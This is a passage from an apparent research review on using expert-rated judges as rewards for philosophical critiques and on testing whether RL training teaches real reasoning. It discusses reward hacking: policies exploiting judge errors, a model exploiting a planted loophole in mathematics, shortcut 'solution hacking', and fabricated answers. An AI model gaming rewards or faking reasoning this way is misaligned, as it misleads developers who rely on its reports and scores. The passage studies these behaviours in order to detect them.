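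The raters ended up largely agreeing about the strength of another critique, even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This is the paper's most direct support for rating arguments separately from conclusions, but it is a single case. Overall, the results suggest that experts can do this reliably for most critiques, provided they agree on what the texts mean. They have more trouble when an argument depends on an intuition.

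### Ranking the better critique higher

A reward mainly needs to rank better texts above worse ones, and Cooper and colleagues measure this with a ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, a judge that prefers the one the expert rated lower gets a penalty equal to the gap between the expert's ratings. If the expert gave 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty is 0.02. If the judge rates the two equally, the penalty is half the gap. The ranking error averages these penalties, first within each position and then across positions.

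Random scoring has an error of 0.173. A random judge gets half of the pairs wrong, so the average gap must be about 0.35. Dividing a judge's error by 0.35 gives the share of the total gap that comes from pairs the judge ranks the wrong way round.

| Judge | Ranking error | Share of the total gap ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
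| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed | 0.131 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Random scores | 0.173 | 50% |

The errors are uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and scientific experiments, where it agreed with experts about as well as frontier models did. In this test, a compressed version with a simple prompt did only moderately better than chance, so a developer can't assume that a judge that works in medicine will also work in philosophy.

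The dataset may make judges look worse than they would on ordinary texts, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately added critiques on which the best judges disagreed. Ranking error also misses cases where a judge scores a bad critique far too high but still below the better ones. A judge that gave 0.9 to the mistaken critique of premise 1 and 0.95 to the correct critique of premise 2 would have a ranking error of zero, despite badly overrating the mistaken one. In training, if every sampled text made the same kind of mistake, such a judge would give them all high rewards and rank them by something other than that mistake.

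Extended reasoning, in which a model works at length before it answers, hardly helped the models of 2025. It lowered the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Both differences are well within the uncertainty. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the comparison shows only the effect of additional reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

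*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Telling the model to think step by step raised its average score for locating the parts of arguments from 0.306 to 0.373, but its score for judging the quality of arguments rose only from 0.383 to 0.389.

Newer models may benefit more from written reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports that it reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the baseline was a bare rating without extended thinking. The evaluation was also small, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2025.

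### Training a judge on expert ratings

The main experiment in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the expert ratings to improve a judge. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a position and a critique and gives a single-digit rating from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.

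A model trained on that average alone could produce a middling score by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The researchers therefore trained the model to spread its probability in a bell shape around the expert's rating. This also penalizes small errors less than large ones, which is reasonable because the experts' ratings are uncertain too.

Five judges were each trained on a different split of the data into training and test critiques. All five ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model did, and training closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. One split had only 343 training critiques. So few examples could hardly teach a model to analyse arguments from scratch, so it evidently had some of the necessary ability already.

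Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. The next table covers critiques from one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or below.

| Author of the critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge gave very high marks to about 17 worthless critiques by models and about 4 by people. The model-written critiques may have received more of these marks because their prose was fluent and confident. The researchers point to another possible reason, which is that Cooper and colleagues had used judge models to select the model-written critiques, and some of the bad ones are in the dataset because judges overrated them. The selection didn't target this Qwen model, so its effect may be small.

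The untrained judge overrated bad arguments by people as well as by models, so the style of model-written prose can explain only part of the problem. The judge gave worthless critiques written by people an average score of 0.62, though the expert had given them at most 0.1.

The fall to 0 percent could also be explained by style, which Cooper and colleagues warn predicts quality in their data. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves, in a recognizable style, are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by learning to give lower scores to prose that sounds like a model's. Such a judge would be a poor reward, because everything a policy submits is model-written, and the policy could raise its score by imitating the researchers' prose.

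### What rewording and translation rule out

To check for this, the researchers had the judges rate reworded versions of the critiques. If the trained judge had memorized phrases or habits of style, its advantage over the untrained judge should have shrunk. The advantage remained, so memorized wording can't be the main reason for the improvement. Gu and colleagues use a similar rewriting step in their reward for research ideas, but here it only tests the judge.

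The judge also gave the reworded critiques nearly the same scores as the originals, both before and after training. Yet before training, it gave 29 percent of the worthless model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more, so a judge can ignore the exact wording of a text and still respond to something other than the argument.

Translation into Mandarin is a more severe test, because no English phrase survives it. The results were mixed at first, and in two of the five divisions the trained judge did worse on the translations than the untrained one. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained one judge for twelve passes over the data instead of three:

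| Test critiques | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

These are ranking errors, so lower is better. After twelve passes, the judge did about as well in Mandarin as in English, even though it had learned from fewer critiques (262 instead of 343). The improvement is therefore unlikely to depend on English vocabulary or idiom. The longer run covers only one of the five divisions.

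The researchers acknowledge that some cues survive both tests. A long critique usually stays long in another language. It makes the same number of points, gives the same examples and attacks the same part of the position. If strong critiques in this dataset tend to develop one objection at length, a judge could learn to prefer that pattern without checking whether the objection succeeds.

The opposite edit, which keeps the style and changes the argument, would test for such cues. Essay B's objection about the promise to a dying friend works because nobody else will learn whether the survivor kept it. An editor could change "nobody else will learn" to "the whole village will learn". The two versions would be equally long and fluent, but in the second, trust is at stake and the objection fails. A judge that follows the argument should score the second version much lower. Experts would have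 to confirm that each edit does what the editor intended, but that takes much less time than rating critiques on seven measures. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument are already close to being such a pair.

Even a judge that passed all of these tests might fail as a reward. The researchers had not yet trained a policy against theirs. They call this a natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. After training, their judge gave none of the 100 worthless critiques a score of 0.9 or more, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. A policy that writes hundreds of thousands of texts could find and exploit the exceptions, as happened with the weak judge in medicine and science.

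### Sound standards or a school's taste

A judge trained on expert ratings also inherits whatever tastes the experts share. In the version of the dataset used in Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), Cooper alone made 946 of the 1,458 ratings. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all list Redwood Research as their affiliation in the paper, and many of the positions come from decision theory and AI safety, where a fairly small community sets the standards. Close colleagues might agree because they share the same training, and hours of discussion could strengthen that agreement.

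The rating instructions contain choices that other philosophers might reject. Raters read the texts fairly literally, and when a position has two equally plausible meanings, they mostly score the critique against the meaning it handles worse. A historian of philosophy who values charitable reconstruction could reasonably do the opposite. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results.

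Still, philosophers of any school can see the mistake about premise 1, because reporting a belief is different from sharing it. Cooper and colleagues also found that ratings near 0 or 1 were easier to settle than those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The objection therefore matters little for a judge that separates worthless critiques from refutations. It matters more for telling decent critiques apart, which the reward has to do once the policy stops making elementary mistakes.

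Models that are stronger in general usually agreed better with the experts. This also counts somewhat against the objection, because it would be odd if the ratings recorded only private preferences. But stronger models may also be better at guessing what a particular community values. And since Cooper rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the best model judges, some of the agreement may have come from her moving her ratings closer to theirs.

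Decision theory problems could be used to test whether a judge has a taste for particular conclusions. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. Epoch AI describes a companion benchmark, DTBench, that separates 407 questions with correct answers from 130 questions about attitudes, such as which choice to favour in Newcomb's problem. Researchers could make the same separation for a judge by giving it critiques of both answers that one-boxers and two-boxers alike consider equally good. If the judge consistently scored critiques of one answer higher, its reward would push a policy towards a conclusion as well as towards better arguments.

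As a broader check, philosophers with different training could rate a few hundred of the same critiques, using the same instructions but without discussing them. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average. If the outsiders' ratings differed from Cooper's by about as little, the charge that the ratings reflect one school's taste would be much weaker.

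## Tests of whether a trained model has learned to reason

Even with an excellent judge, a developer still has to find out what training did to the model. Most experiments on this use mathematics, because an answer key lets researchers vary form and correctness separately. They can keep a solution's layout but falsify its numbers, or assign rewards at random, and then count how many new problems the trained model gets right. Experts would have to grade every result if the experiments used philosophical essays.

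### Training on wrong steps and on scrambled ones

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered the examples that a model learns to imitate. They started with 4,618 correct solutions that a reasoning model had written for mathematics problems. These solutions are long and include checks, dead ends and changes of approach. The researchers trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on different versions of the examples and tested each copy on four mathematics benchmarks.

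| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar phrases removed | 63.0% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted except the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

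Training on solutions with wrong answers produced about two thirds of the gain from correct ones, while training on solutions with shuffled steps produced none. Li and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. Replacing every digit ruined the model's performance, and a solution with a wrong final answer may contain many valid steps. Shuffling also damages content, because a step that corrects an error makes no sense before the error. "Structure" here means the logical order of the steps, which is closer to the substance of the reasoning than headings are.

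The benchmarks are also small. Of the 3.2 points between correct and wrong solutions, 2.5 come from three problems on a test of 30.

Training on examples with false arithmetic can help a model only if it can already do arithmetic. The examples probably taught the model to check its work and try another approach. A reward for argument structure might help a model reason about philosophy in the same way, provided it can already recognize a bad objection when it looks again.

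One version of the training taught only the appearance of reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted 67 percent of the steps, the trained model used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy was 53.5 percent, lower than the untrained model's.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with several rewards, some of them unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose with every reward.

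| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| The required format | 13.8 points |

The misleading rewards often failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The Qwen model often reasoned in computer code, without running it, and its code-based answers were more accurate. The share of these answers rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent, even with rewards that carried no useful information.

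A random reward raises and lowers the probability of each kind of text equally often, so on average it should teach nothing. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to the cap on how much a single update can shift a token's probability. If the cap allows a rise of one fifth, a token with a probability of 50 percent can reach 60 percent, while a token at 1 percent can reach only 1.2 percent. This difference could strengthen what the model already tends to do.

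Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had seen the MATH-500 problems in training. Given only the first 60 percent of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2 percent correctly.

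The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted ones quickly reduced accuracy. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the chat format, since the untrained model did much better without it.

Memorization doesn't explain all the gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the effect of the cap is too small to serve as a learning signal. They propose that a strong model writes few wrong solutions, so random rewards rarely reinforce errors. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task, and the model almost never used code on either, so code-based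 reasoning can't be the only habit that such training strengthens.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the starting model matters apart from the texts it writes. They used two checkpoints of one OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of a pretraining stage on higher-quality data. They trained both on the same stored solutions to synthetic problems, with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

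| Source of the solutions | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same solutions, so their quality can't explain the whole difference. However, with the earlier checkpoint's solutions, one run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, so the other 15 runs must have gained less than half a point on average. The result with the later checkpoint's solutions doesn't depend on a single run.

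In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent. The best run is a flattering measure because picking it requires the correct answers, which the reward was supposed to do without. But the contrast suggests that training can draw out an ability the model already has, even when neither the question nor the reward provides information about the answer.

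In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect rewards. They consider the explanation still open, partly because the experiments differ in models, prompts and caps. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the peculiarities of one model family could affect much of the field.

Experiments on essays should include a run with random rewards, as DR Tulu did for research reports. If philosophers like the essays from that run as much as those from the run that used the rubric, the improvement didn't come from anything the rubric measures. The comparison needs several runs of each kind because results with random rewards vary widely.

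### Better answers or better-placed answers

Developers often test a model on subjects outside its training to see whether a skill has transferred. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found that gains on these tests can come mostly from formatting. In one example, a base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained on mathematics gives the same answer but puts B in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct.

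Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that finds a stated answer in either place. For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82 percent of the original gain was due to format. When language models read the answers instead, the share was 77 percent. The share was close to zero for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained in another way. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the scoring programs to tests they weren't written for, so these figures don't show how much of any published gain is due to format.

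A judge can also confuse format with reasoning in an essay, which has no boxed answer, if it looks for an objection under a heading. Rewording the essay can sometimes expose this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model was trained against another model that scored individual reasoning steps. When the answers were rephrased, 43 percent of the reward gained in training disappeared.

### Cutting the reasoning short

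A model may write pages of reasoning that have no influence on its answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a test for this called TRACE. It cuts the written reasoning off at several points, has the model answer from what remains, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

Some invented figures show how this works:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
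|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that works through the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Model that uses a shortcut | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole and compared it with a version that didn't exploit one. Both models earned a reward of 0.9 with their full reasoning, but the exploiting model hardly needed it, since it earned its reward much earlier in the reasoning. This difference could not be detected from the length of its reasoning.

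A model may answer early without cheating, because the problem is easy or because it remembers the solution or works it out without writing down the steps. The test shows whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning was valid.

To adapt this test to philosophy, a developer could cut off a model's draft notes at several points, have it write the objection from what is left, and ask experts to rate the results. If the ratings don't depend on how much of the notes remains, the notes probably didn't contribute to the objection. The objection could still be excellent, since the model may have memorized a good one.

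### Right answers by invalid routes

Researchers can also leave the reasoning unchanged and check whether it supports the answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or generalizing from a few cases. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and judged about 35 percent to be hacks. The researchers then had a panel of three language models audit thousands more.

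The panel found shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the share reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model.

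Ren and colleagues regard these rates as minimums because the panel missed 39 percent of the hacks that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17 percent of the clean solutions. This holds only when hacks are common. If 10 percent of solutions were hacks, a panel with these error rates would flag about 21 percent (0.61 × 10 + 0.17 × 90). The low rate for textbook problems shows that false alarms must be much rarer there. The panel's accuracy evidently varies between sets of problems, so the true rates could be higher or lower than reported.

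The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied sets of candidates until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of deriving the answer. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the final multiplication proves the answer is right. The model's reasoning was sound, even though it avoided the skill the problem was meant to test.

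The researchers also told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. So more than half of the lost accuracy had come from answers the panel considered hacked. On some competition problems, models gave more sound solutions when told not to take shortcuts, so a shortcut doesn't always mean the model lacks the skill.

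The link between these shortcuts and reinforcement learning is conjecture. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, and so did Claude Opus until version 4.8, which took more. Released versions differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of rewarding final answers.

### Arguments left out of training

Few studies test whether training on one kind of argument improves another. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona included such a test when they trained small Llama models with their composite reward for scientific argument. They left one task from the earlier imitation training, answering questions about papers from several passages of evidence, out of the reinforcement learning. They report that scores on this task still rose substantially during reinforcement learning, and take this as a sign of transferable reasoning.

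Their more detailed results for the smaller model don't support this. All three measures of overlap with a human-written answer fell slightly during reinforcement learning, the main one from 86.85 to 85.49. In a variant trained without written reasoning, the main measure rose from 43.43 to 78.28. Most other models' answers to these questions score around 80, so the initial average of 43 suggests that many answers were missing or malformed. The rise may mean only that the model learned to give an answer in the expected place.

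Overlap can also penalize a correct answer. One training question is about which metrics to use when comparing an image-recognition system with its rivals. The passage lists several versions of a metric called average precision. The reference answer lists average precision and three techniques that a rival system uses, none of which is a metric. A model that answered correctly would score lower than one that made the same mistake. The study therefore doesn't show whether the arguments improved.

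### Whether checkable tasks narrow a model

If reasoning skills transfer from mathematics to philosophy, developers might not need proxy rewards for essays. A 2026 essay, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, raises the possibility that heavy training on checkable tasks instead damages philosophical ability. A checkpoint from the middle of training might then be better at philosophy than the finished model.

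The essay suggests three ways this could happen. Training may reduce the range of ideas a model produces. It may also discourage the model from admitting uncertainty, because "I don't know" gets a reward of 0 while a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right gets 0.2 on average. This would be particularly harmful in philosophy, where the right response is often that a question is unsettled or confused. The model's prose may also become formulaic and compressed in ways that hide imprecision, though the essay considers this less important.

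The essay also reports the view of Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophy and AI safety. Dai thinks AI abilities are skewed towards short tasks with easily checked results even more than human abilities are, and that models are even worse at philosophy than people. Dai worries that systems that are good at persuasion but weak at philosophy could derail philosophical progress.

The best evidence for narrowing comes from mathematics and code, where trained models do better on a single attempt but base models can solve more problems given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, and training makes it solve one always and the other never. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10 to 50 percent. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve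 only one.

Other findings conflict with this. According to the essay, some groups report that longer, better-controlled training expands what a model can solve, and Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards took their Qwen model above its estimated ceiling on new arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi found narrowing in three models, which lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7 percent, but those models were trained with rewards based on their own answers instead of an answer key.

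As evidence of overconfidence, the essay cites OpenAI's o3, which fabricated answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people, compared with 16 percent for the earlier o1. Those questions have settled answers, so the figures don't show how either model handles unsettled questions.

None of this measures philosophical ability, and the essay acknowledges that apparently nobody has compared checkpoints on it. Generally stronger models usually agree more with experts about the quality of critiques, which is some indirect evidence against the hypothesis. But a model could become better at judging arguments while producing a narrower range of its own. Training on checkable tasks also helps a model follow a long argument and check its steps, and asking for several different answers may recover the lost variety.

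A fair comparison would be difficult, because an early checkpoint may not follow instructions, and may already have imitated solutions by models trained on checkable tasks. Developers could give each checkpoint the same brief instruction training, then ask philosophers to grade its best essay from many attempts. The essay also suggests questions with false premises, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent. (He proved no such thing.)

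### Testing a model that objects to utilitarianism

Suppose a developer uses a rubric to train a model to write objections to utilitarianism. After training, nearly every objection names a premise, describes a case and answers a likely reply. In a typical one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. The objection is that utilitarianism approves of the killing, because five lives contain more happiness than one, even though the killing is plainly wrong.

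The objection that a surgeon could kill a patient for their organs is a serious one for act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. Rule utilitarianism judges an act by the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most happiness. If surgeons were allowed to kill patients for their organs, people would avoid hospitals, so the best rules probably forbid it and the objection doesn't apply. Asking the model for an objection to each theory would therefore help show whether it has learned a template that it applies to both.

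The table adapts this test and the others to the same model. The experts are philosophers who don't know which model wrote each text.

| What the developer varies | Result that suggests style | Result that suggests reasoning | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory in the prompt: act or rule utilitarianism | The model uses the surgeon against both | It drops the surgeon for rule utilitarianism, or argues that the best rules would allow the killing | The model may remember standard objections to both theories |
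| The reward: the rubric or chance | Experts rate the objections from both runs equally | Experts prefer the objections from the rubric run | Experts may like the layout that the rubric rewards |
| The examples for imitation: sound objections, or equally polished ones that miss | Both copies of the model improve equally | The copy trained on sound objections hits its target more often | A model that could already argue well may ignore the bad content |
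| How much of its draft notes the model keeps | Objections are equally good wherever the cut falls | Objections improve as more of the notes remain | The model may reason without writing the steps down |
| The wording: plain rewrites of objections from before and after training | Experts no longer prefer the later ones | Experts still prefer the later ones | The rewriting may repair or damage an argument |
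| What experts grade: the decisive step instead of the whole text | The step only asserts that the theory "ignores the separateness of persons" | The step derives the problem from what the theory says | Experts may disagree about which steps need support |
| The subject: a theory left out of training, such as Kant's ethics | Only the layout carries over | More objections to the new theory hit their target | Published objections to that theory may be in the model's memory |
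| The checkpoint: 50 objections from before training and 50 from after | The later set repeats a few cases in new words | The later set contains more distinct, sound objections | Experts must decide when two objections are really the same |
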